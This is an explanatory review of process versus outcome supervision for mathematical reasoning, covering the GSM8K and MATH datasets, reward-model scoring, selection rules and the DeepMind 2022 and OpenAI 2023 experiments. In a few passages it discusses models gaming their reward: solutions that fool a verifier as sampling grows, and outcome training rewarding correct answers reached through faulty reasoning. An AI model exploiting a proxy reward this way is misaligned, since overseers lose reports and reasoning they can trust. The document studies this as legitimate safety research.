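# Process and outcome supervision on mathematical reasoning: what the experiments show

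## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model that solves problems in several steps. Outcome supervision labels only the final answer, as right or wrong. Process supervision addresses the steps, either by labeling them individually or by giving the model worked solutions to imitate. Mathematics suits a comparison of the two because a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps.

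All of this assumes a model that writes out its working. A language model can answer a question at once, or it can first write a series of short reasoning steps, a format called chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model writes down both facts and the sum 3 + 2 = 5 before it answers 5. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model of 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of problems when it was trained to write steps first and 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer alone. Writing steps did not always help at the time, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) found that its models did worse on harder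 problems when they wrote a solution first.

The choice of feedback matters because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, which outcome supervision then rewards. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) also argues that process supervision has a safety advantage, because step labels reward reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas a right outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour that a model may learn to exploit. Under either kind of feedback, the written steps need not match the computation inside the network that produced the answer, so process supervision applies only to the written reasoning.

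### The two datasets

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. People wrote the problems and a solution to each in ordinary language. Each problem takes two to eight steps and needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each. Every final answer is a whole number, so a program can grade it by matching strings.

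MATH is a harder dataset of 12,500 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from American high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each solution ends in a boxed answer, which a program extracts and compares with the reference answer, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

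In a sample problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellows (one group) or two different colours out of four (six groups), so the answer is 7. Short answers like this are easy to grade, but a correct one is weak evidence that the working is correct, because a solver who added Tom's four colours to his three yellow marbles would also write 7.

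### One solution, two sets of labels

DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example of the same thing, in a model's solution to a GSM8K problem. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model first correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gives the correct final answer, 12.

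The final answer, 12, is correct. The second sentence of the solution is nonsense, although its arithmetic is correct. A solution that reaches the right final answer through wrong reasoning is called a false positive. The researchers picked this example because it is bad, so it doesn't show how often false positives occur.

A reward model scores the solutions written by another model, called the generator. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from labels that depend only on the final answer. DeepMind's ORM makes a prediction after every step, but all the steps of a solution carry the same label. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from labels on whether the steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the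 correct solution. The steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. These rules give the face-mask solution the following labels.

| Step | Label for the ORM | Label for the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The third line is marked incorrect in the PRM column even though 12 is the right answer. Each step label in this scheme judges the solution up to that point, and by the third line the solution already contains a mistake. Lightman and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's 2023 study, supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step, so they would give the third line no label.

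The labels also differ when a solution contains correct steps but reaches a wrong answer. In another GSM8K problem, a bird flies south, then north, then south again, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. DeepMind's model correctly computes the three legs as 300, 36 and 110 miles, but then adds them all to get 446 instead of subtracting the northward leg to get 374. The ORM's label is "incorrect" for the whole solution, including the three correct lines. The PRM's labels are "correct" for those three lines and "incorrect" from the addition onwards. A PRM's labels therefore show where a solution goes wrong, while an ORM has to learn this from many such examples. Lightman and colleagues call this difficulty the credit-assignment problem and regard it as the main reason to expect a PRM to do better.

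After a given step, the ORM estimates the probability that the solution will end in the right answer, while DeepMind's PRM estimates the probability that all the steps so far are correct. Ranking whole solutions requires a single score for each. OpenAI's researchers used the ORM's prediction at the end of the solution. For the PRM, they multiplied the probabilities of the individual steps, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.405. Multiplication slightly penalises longer solutions. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81, while ten give 0.60.

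The ORM goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, who called it a verifier. They briefly trained a generator on the GSM8K solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those labels. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues note that concurrent work by Shen and colleagues took a similar approach, with one model that both wrote and ranked solutions. They also note a weakness of their method: some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, as in the face-mask example, and are labelled correct in the training data.

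Outcome labels take almost no work to produce once a dataset has reference answers. Step labels need a person who can follow the mathematics, or an automatic substitute. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used an early substitute that marked a step in a wrong-answer solution, and every step after it, as incorrect if no right-answer solution contained an equivalent step. Later researchers mostly preferred Monte Carlo step labels, which are based on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer.

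### Where the supervision enters

The simplest use of process supervision is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the generator to reproduce written solutions word by word, without a reward model. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because people wrote the steps that the model imitates.

Researchers can also use a reward model to choose among a generator's finished solutions, without changing the generator. Lightman and colleagues used only this design. They kept one fixed generator at each model size and judged each reward model by how often it picked a solution with the right answer.

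In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the generator itself. DeepMind's researchers used a form called expert iteration, in which the generator writes many attempts, a selection rule keeps some of them, and the generator trains on those. The selection rule determines the kind of supervision. It can keep solutions whose final answer is right, or the solution with the highest ORM score. With a PRM, the researchers made the selection one step at a time: the generator proposed 96 versions of the next step, the one the PRM scored highest was kept, and the generator continued from there.

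A result from one of these designs may not hold in another. A reward model used for ranking only has to order solutions from a fixed generator. Under reinforcement learning, the generator drifts towards whatever earns reward, so mistakes that the reward model overrates become more common. Ranking can run into a similar problem when there are many solutions to choose from. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as their verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall, which they attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. Only a reinforcement learning experiment can show whether a PRM that beats an ORM at ranking is also the better training signal.

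Many systems also mix the two kinds of supervision, so neither label fully describes them. For example, a generator may be trained to imitate human solutions, which is process supervision, and an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained with outcome supervision, may then rank its outputs.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Suppose the generator has written N solutions to one problem. Let *aᵢ* be the final answer of solution *i* and *rᵢ* the score a reward model gives it. Researchers use three rules to choose a single answer.

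Best-of-N takes the answer of the solution with the highest score. Majority voting ignores the scores and takes the commonest answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here the bracket counts 1 when solution *i* gives the answer *a* and 0 when it does not. Reward-weighted voting, which Li and colleagues introduced, lets each solution vote with its score:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

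The problem about Beth's cookies can show how the rules differ. In this invented example, four of eight solutions treat each batch as a single dozen and get 3, three get the correct answer, 6, and one doesn't divide the cookies among the people and gets 96.

| Final answer | Solutions | Score of each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

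Majority voting returns 3, best-of-8 returns 96, and the weighted vote returns 6, the correct answer. The weighted vote is not guaranteed to be correct. If the three correct solutions had scored 0.25 each, their total would have been 0.75, and the weighted vote would also have returned 96.

Majority voting is the usual baseline because it needs no reward model and is hard to beat. A reward model adds little if it does no better than the vote. Wang and colleagues, who proposed majority voting under the name self-consistency, used it to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single solution to 74.4% with a vote among 40 solutions.

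How much a reward model appears to add also depends on the rule used to select an answer. Li and colleagues tried all three rules on GSM8K. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 as generator, majority voting scored 80.0%, the verifier's top choice (best-of-N) 65.9% and the weighted vote 82.3%. With the weaker davinci model, they scored 21.3%, 27.0% and 30.6%, so the verifier's top choice beat the plain vote. Uesato and colleagues, who mostly report weighted votes, found them better than the top choice by about one percentage point. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighting and report best-of-N. Both kinds of voting work only where a program can tell that two answers are the same. Best-of-N does not need this, so it would also work for proofs or essays if a reward model could score them.

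### Two error rates

Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the chosen final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with the right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. The face-mask solution therefore adds only to trace error. The bird solution adds to final-answer error but is excluded from trace error because its final answer is wrong.

Uesato and colleagues defined trace error this way because they cared about mistakes that an easy check would miss. A tutoring program can discard a solution whose answer doesn't match the answer key, but that check won't catch a solution that reaches the right number through a false step, such as saying there are two days in a day.

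Because trace error is measured only on the problems a method answers correctly, two methods with very different final-answer errors are judged on different sets of problems. Suppose a method answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly, with a wrong step in 80 of those 800 solutions. Its final-answer error is 20% and its trace error is 10%. The share of all problems with a right answer and wrong working is 8%. If the method improves and answers another 100 problems correctly, with a wrong step in 30 of the new solutions, its trace error rises to about 12%, although the working on the first 800 has not changed.

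The selection rule also affects trace error, because annotators need one particular solution to read. DeepMind's researchers chose a random solution with the winning answer after a majority vote, and the highest-scoring one after a weighted vote. A reward model can therefore lower trace error without changing any final answers, by giving a higher score to the better-argued of two solutions with the same answer.

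Measuring trace error is slow because people have to read the solutions, whereas a program can grade final answers for the whole test set in moments. DeepMind's annotators read 200 right-answer solutions for each model. The 2022 study reports both final-answer error and trace error. The 2023 study used a program to grade only the final answers of the solutions that the reward models selected, so its comparison of PRM and ORM does not measure trace error.

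## DeepMind's 2022 experiment on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, using the same pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters as the base throughout. They trained on 7,118 problems, kept 256 for validation and tested on 1,319. At test time, each generator produced 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers then chose the answer by majority vote, or by a reward-weighted vote when they had a reward model.

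The experiment mainly compares two generators. The imitation generator learned from GSM8K's human-written solutions through supervised fine-tuning. It trained for only 70 steps, a little more than two passes through the data, before its loss on the validation problems began to rise. The outcome-only generator trained only on its own solutions that reached the right final answer. To get it to write out steps, the researchers put five training problems and their written solutions into its prompt (few-shot prompting). It therefore needed only one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

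### Expert iteration

The outcome-only generator learned by expert iteration, the form of reinforcement learning that the researchers used throughout. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method for the board game Hex. It alternates between improvement and imitation. In the improvement step, a slow search finds better moves than the network would choose by itself. For Hex, this was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations before each move. In the imitation step, the network trains to reproduce what the search found. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds still better moves.

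For word problems, the model searches by writing many solutions and discarding most of them. The prompted base model got about 22% of single attempts right, so 96 attempts at a problem would contain about 21 right answers on average, and far more for easy problems than for hard ones. Fine-tuning on the selected solutions makes similar ones more likely in the next round. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds and kept the best of the five resulting models.

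Their three selection rules let different mistakes through. Selection by final answer, which Zelikman, Wu and Goodman (2022) had proposed in *STaR*, would keep the face-mask solution. Zelikman and colleagues warn that this method yields many poor explanations on tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as those with only two possible answers. Guessing rarely succeeds on GSM8K, where the answer can be any whole number. Selection by ORM doesn't use the answer key, so it can also keep solutions with wrong answers. Selection by PRM works one step at a time and stops at a final answer or after 15 steps.

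Expert iteration is simple by later standards because the generator trains only on selected solutions. Even so, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that a similar method, which trains only on samples that earned a positive reward, is competitive with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Results

The table gives the results for the ten systems whose solutions the annotators read. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, is the share of all problems that a system answered correctly without a wrong step. This calculation assumes that the 200 solutions annotators read for each system are typical of all its solutions with correct answers.

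| Training of the generator | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error | Right answer, no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Imitation, then selection by final answer | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 70% |
| Outcome-only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
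| Imitation, then selection by final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% | 83% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 83% |
| Prompt, then selection by ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81% |
| Imitation, then selection by ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84% |
| Imitation, then selection by PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 84% |

With answers chosen by vote and no reward model, the outcome-only generator got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the imitation generator 22.3%, a difference of about 16 problems out of 1,319. Both did much better than the prompted base model, which got 41.5% wrong with the same vote. When each generator instead wrote one solution, always choosing the most likely next token, the outcome-only generator did better, with 36.4% wrong compared with 41.1% for the imitation generator. Training on final-answer labels, which take less work to collect, therefore did about as well on final answers as training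 on written solutions.

Theory gives some reason to expect a result like this. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. GSM8K solutions are short, which limits these factors. The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to earn reward and does not show whether its reasoning is sound.

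The two generators differed in their working. Among solutions that reached the right answer, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-only generator's and 11.4% of the imitation generator's, or about 40 and 23 of the 200 they read for each. These percentages are averages over annotators who often disagreed. For the outcome-only generator, both annotators found an error in 7.9% of solutions and at least one did in 31.7%, and 19.8% is the midpoint.

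When final-answer training followed imitation, it lowered final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% but raised trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%. Uesato and colleagues read the increase as support for the view that outcome training leads models to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, though they note that it isn't statistically significant. The increase amounts to one or two solutions in 200, and the share of all problems with both a correct answer and error-free working rose slightly, so this is weak evidence that outcome training makes good working worse.

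Adding an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) cut the imitation generator's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% and the outcome-only generator's from 19.8% to 12.4%, a proportionally smaller drop. Replacing the ORM with a process-supervised reward model (PRM) lowered the imitation generator's final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and its trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. The researchers also tried the automatic step labels of Li and colleagues, which gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, slightly worse than with the ORM.

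The best figures on both measures, 12.7% and 3.4%, came from a generator that first imitated human solutions and then trained on solutions selected by an ORM. This system combines process supervision, in the form of written solutions, with a reward model trained only on final answers, and it used no step labels. In their conclusion, the researchers give 13.8% as the best outcome-based result and 12.9% as the best process-based one, so they place the 12.7% system in neither category.

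The DeepMind researchers present 3.4% as an improvement on a previous best trace error of 14.0%, which they list under Google's PaLM model. The origin of that baseline is uncertain. They cite *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), and in an appendix to that paper, 7 of 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers are counted as imperfect, which is also 14%. Those solutions came from a different Google model, LaMDA, and only one of the seven had reached its answer through incorrect reasoning. If this count is the source, the baseline rests on 50 solutions and includes flaws more minor than the word "error" suggests.

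Reinforcement learning helped most when no reward model chose among the solutions at test time. With a single solution per problem, training the imitation generator on solutions selected by an ORM cut its final-answer error from 41.1% to 31.2%. When an ORM chose among 96 solutions at test time, the same training cut the error only from 14.8% to 12.7%. Much of the gain from this training was therefore also available by using the reward model to choose among the imitation generator's solutions at test time.

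The reward model's score also serves as a measure of confidence. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline a problem when the chosen solution scored below a threshold. With imitation and a PRM, final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when the system declined 30% of problems, and to 1.5% when it declined half. Declining 30% removed 396 answers, about 161 wrong and 235 right, and left 923, of which about 25 were wrong. The error fell by a factor of about five with either an ORM or a PRM, so this benefit didn't depend on human step labels. For the outcome-only generator, it fell by a factor of three. The researchers suggest that the score can be a better measure of confidence when the working is usually sound, but they call for further investigation.

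None of these differences carried over to harder problems. Without further training, the systems got between 63% and 68% of final answers wrong on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, with no visible trend by type of supervision. The imitation generator got 67.7% of answers wrong with the PRM, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.6% with a plain majority vote.

### Why the ORM agreed with the step labels

The improvement in working under an ORM is surprising because final-answer labels cannot separate good working from bad when both lead to the right answer. For 162 solutions with 913 human-labelled steps, the researchers compared the ORM's prediction after each step with the step label and the outcome label. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, on which it was trained, only 77% of the time.

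The bird problem shows how this can happen. If an ORM rates the three correct lines of that solution "correct", its ratings match the human step labels on those lines but not the outcome labels it was trained on.

Part of this would happen even if the ORM could not check steps. When it has seen only three correct lines of a solution, it has no information about an error in the fourth. Its best estimate is the share of solutions with this beginning that reach the correct answer, which *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) calls a value. If most of them do, the best prediction is "correct", including for solutions that later fail, so even a perfect estimator would often disagree with the outcome label early in a solution.

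That explanation is incomplete, because the pattern also held at the last step, where there is nothing left to predict. The two labels differ there only for false positives, which are labeled correct in the ORM's training data. Since the ORM's predictions still matched the step labels more often, it must have rated more than half of the false positives "incorrect".

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than checking the answer. The ORM would have to solve the problem inside the network to check the answer, but it can detect an error such as "2 days in a day" from the line alone, and in grade-school mathematics a wrong line usually means a wrong answer. This would also explain why the ORM lowered trace error. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right result.

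The choice of problems may have widened the gap between 85% and 77%. The researchers collected step labels for PRM training only on problems that the imitation generator's majority vote got wrong, and they say they did the same for the validation solutions. Many solutions to such problems start well and end badly, and these are the solutions on which outcome labels and step labels disagree. A random sample of solutions would probably contain fewer disagreements.

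Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, followed up the finding with smaller models, Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They labeled steps without human annotators, marking a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer, with some later corrections. Against these labels, the ORMs classified 74% and 73% of GSM8K steps correctly, compared with about half for random guessing. Reward models trained on such step labels reached 79% and 81%. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, the larger ORM reached 85%, close to the step-trained model's 87%.

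Havrilla and colleagues conclude that an ORM approximates a PRM better when the generator is strong and the task is easy. They explain this by treating the ORM's score as an estimate of the generator's chance of success. If a generator nearly always fails at division, its ORM will give a division problem a low score before the first step appears. The score predicts this generator's results well but is useless for judging the step. A generator that solved every solvable problem would remove the discrepancy, because only a mistake could lower its chance of success. On GSM8K, the ORMs predicted final answers better than the step-trained models did (82% and 85% against 79% and 80%), partly because they could use such patterns.

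*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows the dependence on the reward model more clearly. The researchers used two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels, ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV, to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The resulting models scored 41.5 and 45.3 out of 100, respectively, on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. They scored 56.8 and 63.6 on the GSM8K part and 30.3 and 34.3 on the olympiad part, so here too outcome labels did worst on hard problems. Without this training, the same Qwen3 model scored 63.8 when it wrote out a check of each solution before giving its verdict.

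Fan and colleagues then trained this written checking with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only for a correct verdict on the whole solution, yet its score on finding wrong steps rose to 77.7 with 3,200 labelled solutions. After one pass through the data, a version that labelled steps without writing out a check gained 0.7 points, against 13.9 with the check. Outcome labels thus improved step judgement mainly where the model could already check steps and had room to write the check out. DeepMind's ORM, which writes nothing before its verdict, is closer in form to the weaker methods. Its 85% agreement is also easier to reach than a high score on ProcessBench, since a model can label most steps correctly and still miss the exact place where a solution fails.

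They support this with an inequality that states when good verdicts on the outcome require knowledge of the steps. Let *Z* be the written check, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome label and *R* what the network has computed about the solution before it writes anything. If *Pₑ* is the rate of wrong verdicts, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side measures how much the written check tells us about the step labels beyond what *R* already contains. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check. The second is the entropy of the verdict's error, which is small when verdicts are nearly always right. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew every step label. It is small in mathematics because whether the steps are right nearly determines whether the answer is right. The bound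 shows that the check contains information about the steps, although the model may still fail to turn it into accurate labels.

The third term makes DeepMind's warning about other domains precise. An AI agent that uses search engines and other tools can fail because it omitted an action, even when no step is clearly wrong. With the same training, the model that had gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench gained 2.5 points in accuracy at finding the first error on a benchmark of such tasks. Even in mathematics, one weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept improving at judging outcomes while its step judgements got worse.

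### What the experiment can attribute to step feedback

The widest gap in trace error that Uesato and colleagues report without a reward model is between a generator trained on its own text (19.8%) and one trained to imitate human solutions (11.4%). The imitation generator received no feedback on its steps. A model trained on written solutions learns which steps are right, but it also learns how people set out a calculation, and annotators may respond to both. Of five randomly chosen solutions marked as trace errors for the outcome-only generator, one was marked down only for a blank line before the answer, and the researchers themselves would have accepted it. Another repeated variants of "3 times as many girls as boys" line after line before it reached the right total. Imitating tidy solutions discourages such writing, while selecting solutions by their final answer does not.

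With an ORM added, the two systems differ in their ORMs as well as their generators. Each ORM was trained on its own generator's solutions. The imitation generator's ORM started from the model that had already learned from human solutions, while the outcome-only generator's ORM started from the base model. The difference between 12.4% and 4.4% trace error could therefore come from better solutions to choose among, a better ORM, or both.

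The comparison of the PRM with the ORM comes closest to testing step feedback, since it keeps the imitation generator fixed. But the researchers initialised the PRM from the ORM, because they had human labels for only 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The ORM's training pool contained 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 683,000 in all. The PRM therefore also benefited from the outcome labels, and its results show what a small set of step labels adds to them. The researchers nonetheless call imitation with PRM reranking "purely process-based" in their conclusion.

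With step labels, about nine more of the 1,319 problems had correct final answers and about two more of 200 solutions had correct working, differences too small to settle much. Even the nine problems are in doubt, because a second table in the paper lists the imitation generator's error with a reward-weighted vote as 14.1%, while the main table lists 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Either the second table's figure is for the PRM, or the two reward models tied. The conclusion also misstates two trace errors, though neither slip affects the argument. It gives 12.7% instead of 12.4% for the outcome-only generator with an ORM, and 3.4% instead of 3.5% for the imitation generator with a PRM.

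Under reinforcement learning the PRM had no advantage, with 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% reasoning error against the ORM's 12.7% and 3.4%. But the systems differed in more than their labels. During training, the PRM system selected solutions step by step, while the ORM system chose among finished solutions. When the researchers tried step-by-step selection at test time, it raised final-answer error by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all 96 candidates for a step made the same mistake, so there was no good step to choose. In training, this procedure may have cancelled out any benefit from the PRM's better labels. The researchers also picked the best of the five training rounds by its error on the test problems, which makes the results of every system that used reinforcement learning look slightly better than they should.

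The results in the table fit DeepMind's claim that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. Every system with trace error below 6% used a reward model to choose its solutions. Human step labels were not necessary, however, since imitation followed by final-answer training reached 3.7%, level with the PRM systems, when an ORM chose among the solutions.

Of the systems not trained on human solutions, the best started from the prompted base model and trained on solutions selected by an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). Apart from the five solutions in its prompt, all its supervision came from final answers. It got 13.8% of answers wrong, with a trace error of 5.5%, and it matched the imitation generator with an ORM on the share of problems with a right answer and no wrong step. Trace error had been 12.4% when solutions were selected by final answer,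 and the researchers attribute the fall to the ORM's ability to recognise correct steps. That is plausible, but the amount of training text also changed. Selection by final answer kept every solution with a right answer, including those with flawed steps, while selection by ORM kept one solution per problem. Keeping one right-answer solution per problem at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from the ORM's ability to pick better solutions, but the researchers ran that version only for the generator that had already imitated human solutions.

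## OpenAI's 2023 experiment on competition problems

DeepMind's experiment left open whether step labels would help more on harder problems, or if there were many more labels. Lightman and colleagues took up both questions at OpenAI. They used a stronger base model and the MATH dataset instead of GSM8K. They trained their PRM on about 800,000 human step labels covering 75,000 solutions, while DeepMind had human labels for 1,560 solutions. They released the labels as the PRM800K dataset.

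The generator and both reward models started from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict the next token, not on human preferences. The researchers first trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Because a PRM needs clear boundaries between steps, they then taught the generator to put each step on its own line. They prompted the model to solve training problems, kept the solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned on those for a single pass. DeepMind's selection by final answer used the same filter, but here the purpose was to teach the format and no new skills. After this, they kept the generator fixed and did not train it with reinforcement learning.

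The researchers set aside 500 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, chosen at random, for testing. They added the other 4,500 to the training data because they were collecting labels on many solutions to the same problems and worried about overfitting. The generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and the researchers compared the two reward models by best-of-N. Both models chose from the same solutions, so any difference between their results can only come from which solutions they chose.

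### From step probabilities to one score

OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a suggestion that is valid but doesn't help. After each step, the PRM assigns a probability to each of the three labels. The researchers counted neutral steps as correct, so a step with probabilities of 0.6 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for negative scores 0.9. The score of a solution with *T* steps is the product of its step scores *pₜ*:

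$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Lightman and colleagues define the PRM's score for a solution as the probability that every step is correct. This definition doesn't require the steps to be independent. The PRM was trained only on steps up to the first mistake, so the steps before the one it was judging were always correct. Its score for a step is therefore best read as the probability that the step is correct if all the earlier steps are, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplication would suit DeepMind's PRM less well, because each of its predictions already covers all the earlier steps, so doubt about an early step would be counted again at every later one.

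An alternative is to score a solution by its lowest step score. The two rules can rank solutions differently, as in this invented example of two solutions with three steps each.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.684 | 0.80 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.728 | 0.75 |

Solution B has the higher product because it has one doubtful step and two nearly certain ones. Solution A has the higher minimum, which depends only on the third step.

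The choice of rule made little difference. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the product solved 78.2% of the 500 problems and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When the researchers counted neutral steps as incorrect instead of correct, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. They chose the best of these four rules by comparing them on the test problems, so the reported 78.2% may be slightly inflated, but even the worst rule scored five points above the ORM.

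Whether the product is the right rule depends on what the step scores mean. With Monte Carlo step labels, every score is a prediction about the final answer, so the scores overlap, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) advises against multiplying them. In its tests, the score after the last step worked significantly better than the product or the minimum for models trained on these labels. The trend was the opposite for models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The difference can be small, however. When *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product for its own reward model, choosing among eight solutions, the averages for four generators differed by at most one percentage point. The product is still used for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, for example in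 *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which uses the minimum for PRMs whose scores are not probabilities.

### Results on the 500 problems

The PRM's choice had the right final answer on 391 of the 500 problems (78.2%), the ORM's on 362 (72.4%) and the majority vote's on 348 (69.6%). Most of the progress on MATH at the time came from the generator. The first author's talk on the paper, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (Lightman, 2023), gives the best result before GPT-4 as 50.3%, and the majority vote among GPT-4's solutions was 19 points above that.

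The PRM's lead of 29 problems over the ORM is probably not due to the choice of test problems. The lead is 5.8 points, and the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points if the two figures came from separate sets of 500 problems. Both models were tested on the same problems, which should make the real uncertainty smaller. The ORM's 2.8-point lead over the vote is much less certain. These estimates don't account for chance variation between training runs. Lightman said in his talk that the team "only got one go at the whole process using GPT-4" because the labels were so expensive. The paper's error bands show only how the result varies with the solutions sampled.

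The PRM did better than the ORM for every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. A larger pool contains more correct solutions to hard problems but also more wrong ones that look right, so it only helps a reward model that can tell them apart. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The generator solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two in 1,860. A random hundred of those attempts would include a correct one only about 10% of the time, and a majority vote would not find it. The PRM ranked first a correct solution that applies several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess.

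Lightman and colleagues picked that example by hand, and they also show mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up as they began. The generator's solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible pairs of moves and five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, so it answers 1/6. But Bob now holds two balls of the colour he received and can return either one, so there are ten favourable ways and the answer is 1/3. The mistaken count of five sounds reasonable because there are five colours, and the PRM did not flag it.

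The process reward model (PRM) was better at arithmetic. Lightman said in a talk that letting the generator use tools had not raised the result above 78%, and he attributed this partly to the PRM's skill at catching calculation errors. If 99 out of 100 solutions to a long algebra problem contain such an error, a reward model that notices these errors can pick out the remaining solution, which provides much of the benefit of a calculator.

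The researchers also split the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them. The PRM led in all five. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, because the larger pool contained wrong solutions that the ORM rated above correct ones. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same solutions.

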